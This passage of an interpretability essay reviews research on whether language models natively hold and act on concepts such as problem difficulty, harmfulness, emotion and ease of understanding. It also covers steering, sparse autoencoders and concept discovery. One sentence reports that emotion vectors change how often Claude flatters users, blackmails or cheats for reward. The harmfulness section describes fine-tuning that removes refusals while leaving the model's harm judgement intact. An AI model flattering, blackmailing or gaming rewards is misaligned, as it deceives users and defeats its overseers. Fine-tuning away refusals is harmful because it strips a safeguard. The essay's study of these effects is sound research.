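Other experiments have not found that models have special knowledge of themselves. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two large models to predict which questions each would answer correctly. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's successes better than Llama3-70B did. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) describes a similar test with two 8-billion-parameter models. Each learned from claims about its own behaviour and from claims about the other's, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

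*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour in other cases more than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The result could come from introspection, but it could also arise because the model's explanations and answers draw on the same associations between words and answers. In that case, an explanation may help predict behaviour without describing how the model reached its answer.

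### Making a problem look easier inside the network

None of these probes shows whether difficulty affects what a model does. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the network's activity as it runs. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction their probe learned from the AMC ratings while the model worked on 500 mathematics problems. Steering towards "easy" made its answers shorter and more accurate, and steering strongly towards "hard" made them longer and less accurate.

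The model also wrote more Python code when Lugoloobi and Russell steered it towards "easy". If ease motivated the choice of method, one might expect less code, because a calculation that looks hard is a better reason to write a program. In their example, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached the length limit, while the steered one solved the problem with code, so the steering may have worked mainly by stopping repetition. They report no comparison with a random direction, and they warn that the effect may be specific to this small model.

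Lugoloobi and Russell also followed the difficulty probes while they trained the model further on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Probes for the human ratings held steady or improved, while probes for the model-based ratings became up to 50 per cent less accurate in the early and middle layers. The model-based GSM8K ratings are fixed and describe other models, so they may have become a worse description of this model as it improved. The results therefore do not establish that the training strengthened a human concept of difficulty and erased a machine one. Lugoloobi and Russell had the resources to track only one training run.

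In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to change how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents difficulty by scaling the output of attention heads in its last layer. They identified four heads that seemed to respond to easy problems and four to hard ones. To make a problem look harder, they doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut the output of the "easy" heads to a tenth. The probe's average estimate for problems with a human rating of 3 then rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The opposite change lowered it to 1.6.

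This proves little, because Lee and colleagues had chosen the heads for their effect on that probe. So they repeated the experiment on three models with a new probe and different problems, and compared the chosen heads with other heads. The table shows how far each change moved the new probe's estimate when the aim was to make problems look easier, so a negative number means the change worked.

| Heads changed | Qwen | DeepSeek (distilled) | Llama |
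|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen heads | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Other heads with similar levels of activity | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Random heads | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |

The chosen heads did best in DeepSeek and Llama. In Qwen, where Lee and colleagues first identified them, random heads moved the estimate more than twice as far as the chosen ones.

The effects on behaviour were just as uneven. Making problems look harder lengthened Llama's answers by an average of 267 tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time. In DeepSeek, the same kind of change made answers 101 tokens shorter than changing other heads with similar activity did. Changing the heads to make fairly easy problems look harder shortened Qwen's answers, which Lee and colleagues interpret as giving up early. But in the later experiment, changing the heads to make problems look easier also shortened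 Qwen's answers.

If "hard for me" were a stable part of a model's motives, one would expect the effect to have the same sign at least within that model. Llama behaves as one would expect of a system that works more on harder problems. But the researchers trained their probe on human ratings, so Llama may have been responding to difficulty for people or to something that usually accompanies it. The experiments don't settle whether any of these models can be motivated by how hard a problem is for the model itself.

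### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The separation between a judgement and an action is clearer in chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that each of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represents "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as two different directions.

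A few fixed markers separate the end of a user's request from the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activity at the end of the request with its activity after the markers. Harmfulness and refusal can be distinguished only when the model makes a mistake, because it otherwise refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" the lights in a room because of one alarming word.

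For these mistakes, the model's activity at the end of the request mostly resembled its activity for other requests of the same harmfulness. After the markers, it mostly resembled its activity for other requests with the same outcome. So when the model was about to refuse a harmless request, its activity first resembled that for other harmless requests, then that for other refused requests. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

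Steering along either direction can cause refusals. At the best layers in Llama 3, steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94 per cent of them, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. A model that judged a request harmful would then have to give the answer that sounds like compliance.

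Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction began to change the model's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". So the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly pushes it towards a negative reply, whatever the question.

The harmfulness direction nearly meets the definition of a motivational concept, although the effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen 2. A direction computed from the average difference between two sets of requests may also reflect other differences between the sets.

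Further training separated judgement from action more completely. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness decoded from their internal activity hardly changed. Roskies's patients similarly give the usual moral verdicts without reliably acting on them.

This is a separation between describing harm to people and acting on it, not a missing concept. It also doesn't show a general lack of motivation, because the training targeted refusals, and the concept might still have affected other choices, such as whether to add a warning.

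A sceptic could also question whether "harmful" is the right name for the direction, since the experiment would come out the same if the model represented harmfulness only in the inverted-commas sense, as what people would call harmful. Models may also have several concepts of harm where people use one word, joined to a more uniform tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found a separate harmfulness direction for each category of risk. The direction for hateful and violent requests had an average similarity of only 0.6 to the others, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal direction.

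Zhao and colleagues present their results as proof that the separation can exist, and do not claim to explain how it works in general. Larger models may differ.

### Emotions borrowed from human stories

A model can also apply a concept it learned from people to its own choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and then removed the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector.

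The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one example, a user writes that they have taken a dose of painkiller, given in milligrams, for a sore back. When the researchers raised only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the activity along several vectors changed as a person's emotions would be expected to change on reading the message. To this extent, the model has emotion concepts for describing situations.

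To test whether the concepts affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

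The researchers then added an emotion vector to the model's activations on the words for half of the activities and asked the questions again. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, this means the model would choose a "blissful" activity over an unaltered one with the same original rating about 77 per cent of the time, and a "hostile" one about 15 per cent of the time.

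Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing one belief and observing the effect on a choice. The model was choosing what it would do itself, so the concepts have a motivational role there. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail or cheats to earn a reward, so the effect is not limited to stated preferences. The result counts against the view that a concept learned by predicting people can only be used to predict people.

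It is less clear whether the model applies the emotions to itself. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or Claude. The researchers found no activity that continuously represents Claude's own emotional state, though the model can work it out from earlier parts of the conversation. A single concept, "blissful for someone", could therefore explain the results without a separate concept of "blissful for me".

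How pleasant an emotion is may also matter more than which emotion it is. Across Sofroniew and colleagues' 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector closely followed how well it had predicted preferences beforehand (correlation 0.85). Adding "blissful" might work simply by making an activity look good. The added vectors were also half as large as the network's average activation at those layers, so the model was choosing under conditions that would rarely arise without intervention.

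A deeper doubt is whether these choices are the network's own or those of a character it portrays. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and Claude to a character the author is writing about. An author who decides that a character is desperate will write desperate choices for that character without being desperate. If the network works this way, the experiment shows the motives of Claude as the network portrays it. The rest of the network's computation might not use emotions, or might use them only to decide what the character does next. For many purposes this makes no difference, because the character's choices are what reach the user, but it would matter if the network stopped portraying that character.

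Some sceptics would avoid the word "motive" altogether. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that these systems have unified beliefs or intentions, and recommends reserving words such as "desire" for carefully specified functional roles. The motivational sense used here is one such role. One can accept that an emotion concept changes Claude's choices and still deny that Claude wants anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not imply any experience of emotion.

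The researchers chose emotions because Claude, as an assistant, often expresses enthusiasm or concern but seldom expresses other human-like states outside role-play. They did not choose them because the model represents emotions better, and they assume that a model trained on human text also learns concepts such as hunger and fatigue. If activity inside the network follows the same pattern, fatigue would be a concept that Claude uses to describe people but that rarely affects its own conduct. This would be close to Yudkowsky's suggestion about effort. Researchers could test it directly with the method used for emotions, by adding a "tiring" vector to half of a list of tasks and checking whether the model avoids those tasks.

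### Concepts a model can put into words

Asking a model whether it uses a concept is the simplest test, but it works only if the model can report the concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for reportable concepts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, identifies what a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing, whether or not it does so. They call the part of the model's activity that it is ready to verbalize the J-space.

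The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's work happens in separate systems, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, once the concept "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it could no longer do tasks that depend on intermediate steps of reasoning.

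Blocking the J-space changed what the model could do, so these experiments show more than that concepts can be decoded from it. They mainly concern the descriptive sense, because a model can work out the currency of France without having a preference about France. They also suggest that a model can natively use a concept it cannot report. For example, Claude still uses correct grammar when its J-space is blocked, so at least some of the grammatical distinctions it relies on must be represented elsewhere.

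A model's answer to the question "Do you avoid hard problems?" is therefore weak evidence of whether difficulty affects its choices. The concept of difficulty could enter the J-space whenever a user asks about it but play no part when the model chooses how to solve a problem. Difficulty could also affect its choices through the more automatic processing that the model does not put into words.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who work on the theory that inspired the study, discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They wrote their commentary after several exchanges with an Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is informed criticism but not a separate replication. *J-Space*, Hugging Face's guide to the method, reproduces a small example on an openly available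 model and concludes that the work does not establish whether Claude has subjective experiences.

A more useful experiment on motives would combine the two Anthropic studies. Researchers could make the network represent a task as tiring or difficult, check whether that concept enters the J-space, and see whether the model still avoids the task when they block the concept from entering it. If the avoidance continued, the model would have a motive that it could not report.

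## How to look for a concept the system does not natively use

The experiments on difficulty, harmfulness and emotion all started from words that people already use. If a system has no matching concept, a probe for "easy to understand" can only measure how well the network's activity fits the human labels. Researchers then have to find out what, if anything, serves the same function in the system as ease does for people.

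### What there might be to find

A teacher choosing which of two drafts to send to a pupil would pick the one that is easier to understand. A language model making the same choice might have any of the following in place of the teacher's concept of ease of understanding.

| What the model has | How it might apply to ease | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The same concept with a shifted boundary | It counts a proof as easy even if the proof relies on a definition twenty pages back, because the model can still read those pages | One reading predicts the model's choices, and differs from human judgements on a class of texts that researchers can describe |
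| A combination of native concepts | It has separate readings for rare words and missing steps, from which an observer could calculate ease | No single reading matches ease, but one formula over several readings does so in every task |
| Several concepts that divide the work | One affects the choice of words, and another affects when to add an example | A formula that fits one task fails in the next, and blocking one concept affects only some tasks |
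| A model of how people use the word | It predicts what readers will call easy | The reading follows readers' ratings even where they fail a quiz on the text |
| Nothing | It imitates the style of popular textbooks | No reading or formula does better than the controls, and changing the candidates does not affect the choice |

A model may have more than one of these. Any good language model can predict how people use "easy", so finding that ability does not rule out the others.

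### Searching without a label

A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates that nobody has named. It assumes that a layer's activity x is a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

Here the f's are the directions, and nearly all of the a's are zero at any moment. An encoder turns x into feature values z, and a decoder uses them to build a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

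loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises too much feature activity at once. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest feature values. A language model usually writes the labels, and researchers check whether each label predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

In 2024, an OpenAI researcher described a "stop" neuron in GPT-2 that showed how easily a label can be wrong. The researcher also mentioned features that respond to scattered words in financial news, with no apparent rule for which ones. They favoured a stricter test, which replaces every feature value with the value its label predicts, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much worse it predicts text. They expected basically all existing autoencoders to do terribly on this test.

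Two large evaluations of sparse autoencoders in 2025 were also discouraging. One used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the network's activity. The other tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than the autoencoder did. Asking the model to mention a concept also steered its output better than strengthening the matching feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

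Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these tests were a poor fit for the tool because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. An autoencoder's reconstruction can only lose information, so it should not beat the original activity at detecting a concept that someone can label. Autoencoders are better suited to producing a list of candidate concepts. In one experiment, after a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", its active features included one for words that rhyme with "it" and one for "rabbit", the word that ended the next line. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point. An unreliable feature also does less harm when it is used only to suggest a concept, because researchers can then test the concept directly.

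The distinction is useful, but Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if researchers could not have said beforehand that it was the answer, even if it is as familiar as "rabbit". A concept that people have no word for is harder to find this way. The automatic labels are in ordinary language, so a feature that no short description fits gets a low score, and researchers who keep only well-labelled features would discard it.

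An autoencoder may also miss a concept entirely. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activity from 3,200 known features and tested four designs of autoencoder on it. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. In this data, each of the most common 8 per cent of features is active in at least one sample in 35, while a typical feature is active in about one in 2,200. A concept that a model uses only when it judges explanations could easily be that rare.

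These rates show why a failed search is weak evidence of absence. Suppose researchers start out thinking that a concept is equally likely to be present or absent. Their method finds a present concept with probability r and never reports an absent one. After a failed search,

P(present) = (1 − r) ÷ (2 − r)

If a search fails to find a concept, the probability that the model uses that concept falls by an amount that depends on r, the chance that the search would find the concept if the model used it. If r is 0.08, the probability only falls from 0.50 to 0.48. If r is 0.43, it falls to 0.36. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so r is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by checking how often the same search finds equally rare concepts that they know the model uses.

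A successful search is hard to trust as well. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on activity from real language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders random. In one version, the directions had to stay close to their random starting values.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels explain features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
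| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A feature with a convincing label may therefore not match a distinction the network uses. The comparison is slightly biased against autoencoders, because the version with near-random directions still allowed some learning by letting each direction turn up to 37 degrees.

The tests need checking too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features of artificial data, and several deliberately damaged ones. A good benchmark should rank the perfect one highest. Even that autoencoder has room for only 4,096 of the 16,384 true features, so an autoencoder can also miss a concept because it is too small.

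### Noticing that a list of human concepts is incomplete

Most of an autoencoder's features are irrelevant to any given decision. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for features that make the human concepts behind a decision seem to contradict one another. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But if she dives into the ocean, she can get closer to both, which she can't explain without the concept of depth.

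The method trains three models on the same network activity. The first predicts the decision in whatever way works best. The second, a concept bottleneck model, predicts it from the human concepts alone and learns a direction q for each concept. The third, a sparse autoencoder, learns unlabelled directions d.

Parisini and colleagues then compare these directions, giving more weight to differences that affect the decision. The weights come from

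F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

where p is the first model's predicted probability of one outcome, and g lists how much its score changes with each number in the activity. The average covers examples near the decision boundary, where the prediction is uncertain. The similarity of two directions u and v is

sim(u, v) = uᵀFv ÷ √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv)

which lies between −1 and 1. Two human concepts and an unlabelled direction are "frustrated" if sim(q₁, q₂) has the opposite sign to sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d). The frustration score for the two concepts is the size of the largest such product among all the directions that conflict with them.

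For example, suppose "short" and "easy" have a similarity of 0.3, and an unlabelled direction has a similarity of 0.6 to "short" and −0.4 to "easy". The product of the last two similarities is −0.24, so the three are frustrated and the score is at least 0.24. The direction might represent missing steps, which make a text shorter but harder to follow. The average over many examples is essential because, at a single example, g gᵀ measures only one direction, so every similarity is +1 or −1 and the signs can never conflict.

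In 50 simulations of a navigation problem, frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005), but ordinary angles between the directions did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues also generated 600 artificial data sets. The concept bottleneck model was less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the known ones than when it agreed with them, but the unrestricted model did about equally well in both cases.

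They then left a concept out of two real tasks. To detect sarcastic headlines, the bottleneck model used positive and negative sentiment but not the intensity of the sentiment. To tell gulls from terns in photographs, it used white upper parts and a gull-like shape but not a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two (p = 0.0488). That p-value is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold and comes from ten overlapping splits of each data set. The researchers had also chosen concepts they knew would conflict, so the results show that the measure can respond to a known omission, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

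A low score would not show that the human list is complete. A missing concept that is unrelated to the known ones, as depth is on the flat Earth, causes no conflict. Researchers should therefore also compare the accuracy of the two predictive models. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, the best accuracy that the known concepts allow is

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(R/U)

where R is the part of the signal that the known concepts can recover, and U is everything else that affects the outcome, including noise. If R and U are equal, the known concepts can reach 75 per cent. An unrestricted model that does much better must be using something that is not on the list.

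### Teaching the model a new word

Once researchers have found an unfamiliar concept, they need a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend inventing a word. A new word makes people less likely to assume that the pattern matches a human concept, which calling it "sentiment" would encourage. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may be possible, but compare using one to having to describe a house each time instead of saying "house".

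Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. A model stores each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The team added an embedding e for a new word and kept everything else in the model fixed. They put the word in requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer", and paired each request with an answer that showed the concept and an ordinary answer that did not. Training then chose e to minimise

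average of loss(request containing e, answer with the concept, ordinary answer)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the second. The team used 700 questions, with three sets of answers to each, and tested the word on 100 other questions.

They also asked the model what the word meant. To check its explanation, they used a test they call plug-in evaluation, replacing the word in the request with the explanation and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the difference between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples each method reproduced.

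| Concept | New word | Full explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The project began with an informal experiment on single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack", which seemed wrong. But asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a separate model that had never been taught the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that works like the new one for models but that people would see as unrelated to it.

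Some of the other synonyms may only reflect the embeddings that training started from. The researchers gave the word for frequent use of "like" the same initial embedding as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Just asking for an "accurate" answer reproduced 27 per cent of the difference in length. Before drawing strong conclusions from "lack", researchers should compare it with other odd words.

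The full explanations also relied on a stronger model, which summarised Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word. That model could have based its summaries on the style of the answers rather than their content. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt writes that researchers do not yet know under what conditions models can explain what they have learned in this way.

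A new word can be taught from examples without a definition, so it suits concepts that people can illustrate but not describe. The researchers taught Gemma a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that a reader could not normally see. With the word, Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it was given five examples instead. This does not show that Gemma already used the concept, because training could have found an embedding that combines several other concepts. The word would then let people refer to a derivable concept without making it native.

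### Chess concepts that people did not have

In the reverse case, a chess system had concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its internal activity. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked.

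They started with AlphaZero's choices, so they did not need labels. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues compared its activity along the preferred continuation, h⁺, with its activity along a rejected one, h⁻. They looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻ at every step

If AlphaZero chose the continuation to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because these positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late.

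The team tested whether each vector could be used to teach anything. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They also trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games to see how much any training would help. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The team then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could reproduce them too well, which left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

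Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster saw four puzzles per concept at each stage, for three or four concepts, so the percentages correspond to a combined improvement from 13 of 52 correct answers to 24 of 52. This is encouraging, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions for comparison. Some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles at the end. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, says only that the results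 "suggest" an improvement.

The concepts were partly familiar. One involved provoking the opponent into a small pawn weakness that would make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Grandmasters know about pawn weaknesses and queen sacrifices but would seldom combine them this way. Schut and colleagues suspect that people rely on rules such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero is more flexible about which ideas matter in a position. People may therefore have been able to derive much of what they lacked from concepts they already had.

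### A search for "easy to understand"

Researchers could combine these methods to search a language model that tutors pupils. The following design uses invented numbers.

They would begin with tasks whose difficulty differs for people and for the model.

| | Probably easy for the model | Probably hard for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Adding two small numbers | Working out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game |
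| Hard for people | Translating a page of Latin into Japanese | An unsolved research problem |

The researchers should replace these guesses with measurements, using reading times and quiz results for people and success rates for the model. As with a probe, they should balance long and short texts. They should also include slick but misleading summaries, or the search may find only a prediction of what people will say.

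Next, the researchers would record the model's activity whenever it makes a choice that ease might influence, such as which draft to send, which problem to attempt first or when to give up on a method. They would compare the options it chose with those it rejected, as Schut and colleagues did, to find candidate directions without labels for ease. A sparse autoencoder could divide these into smaller parts, and the frustration measure could pick out parts that conflict with human concepts such as "short" and "easy". The researchers could also train a new word on the drafts the model preferred and ask the model to explain it.

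Suppose researchers find three readings that estimate how many minutes the model would need to solve a problem by recall, by trial and error, and by algebra.

| Problem | Recall | Trial and error | Algebra | Average | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 59 | 59 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average makes B look easier, but the model can solve A in two minutes by recall. The shortest time is therefore a better definition of "easy for the model". No weighted sum of the three readings can always give the shortest time, just as no weighted sum could give "black" in the Othello network. The researchers would have to try other kinds of formula, but a complicated enough formula could fit almost anything. They should use half of the tasks to choose a short formula, then test it on the other half against equally complicated formulas built from random features.

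An intervention could then show whether the model itself combines the readings. Suppose it normally attempts A before B. The researchers swap two of A's readings, so that recall takes 59 minutes and algebra takes 2. A's shortest time is still 2 minutes, so a model that uses the combined concept should still start with A. A model that orders problems by recall time alone would now start with B, whose recall time is 20 minutes. The researchers should also raise A's shortest time to 40 minutes, which should make a model that uses the combined concept start with B.

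The same test could work for how easy a draft is to read, with readings for rare words and missing steps. It should measure which draft the model sends, not which one it labels easy to read.

Finally, the researchers would write down their predictions and test them on new subjects and on readers of a different age. If the formula still predicts the model's choices and swapping readings makes no difference, the model probably has a native concept of ease. If the formula matches measured ease but the choices depend on the separate readings, ease is only derivable. A formula that works for choosing drafts but not for ordering problems would suggest that the model uses several concepts instead of one. If the reading is "easy" for summaries that people misunderstood, the researchers have probably found the model's prediction of people's ratings. If nothing beats the random formulas, they should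 check how often the procedure finds concepts they know the model uses before concluding that ease is absent.

### Pointing a system's search at the concept

In 2022, Wentworth proposed "retargeting the search", a way to use a concept once researchers have located it. He expects that a capable AI may contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. If the AI also has a concept close enough to what people want, researchers could identify the search process and the concept, then make the concept the search's goal instead of relying on training to produce the right goal. The concept could be modest, such as what the user intends.

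Replacing the system's goal requires the search process and the goal to be separate enough that researchers can change one without the other. A system whose motives consist of many small habits would have no single goal to replace. Even in a system that has one, a composed concept is harder to use than a native one. A planning system compares predicted outcomes, so it must evaluate the composed concept's formula for each of them. If the formula exists only in the researchers' software, they would have to supply its result during every comparison.

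The formula also has to remain accurate when the system searches for the highest score. Suppose a draft's score is its true ease plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random drafts, its pick will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations easier than a typical draft. The easiest of the thousand would be about 3.2 standard deviations easier, so the loss is tolerable. But if a few texts have enormous errors, a powerful search is likely to find them.

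A composed concept would also have to keep working through ontological crises. If the system learns a better way to predict when readers will get lost, its old readings for rare words and missing steps may change meaning or fall out of use. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the interventions as the system changes.
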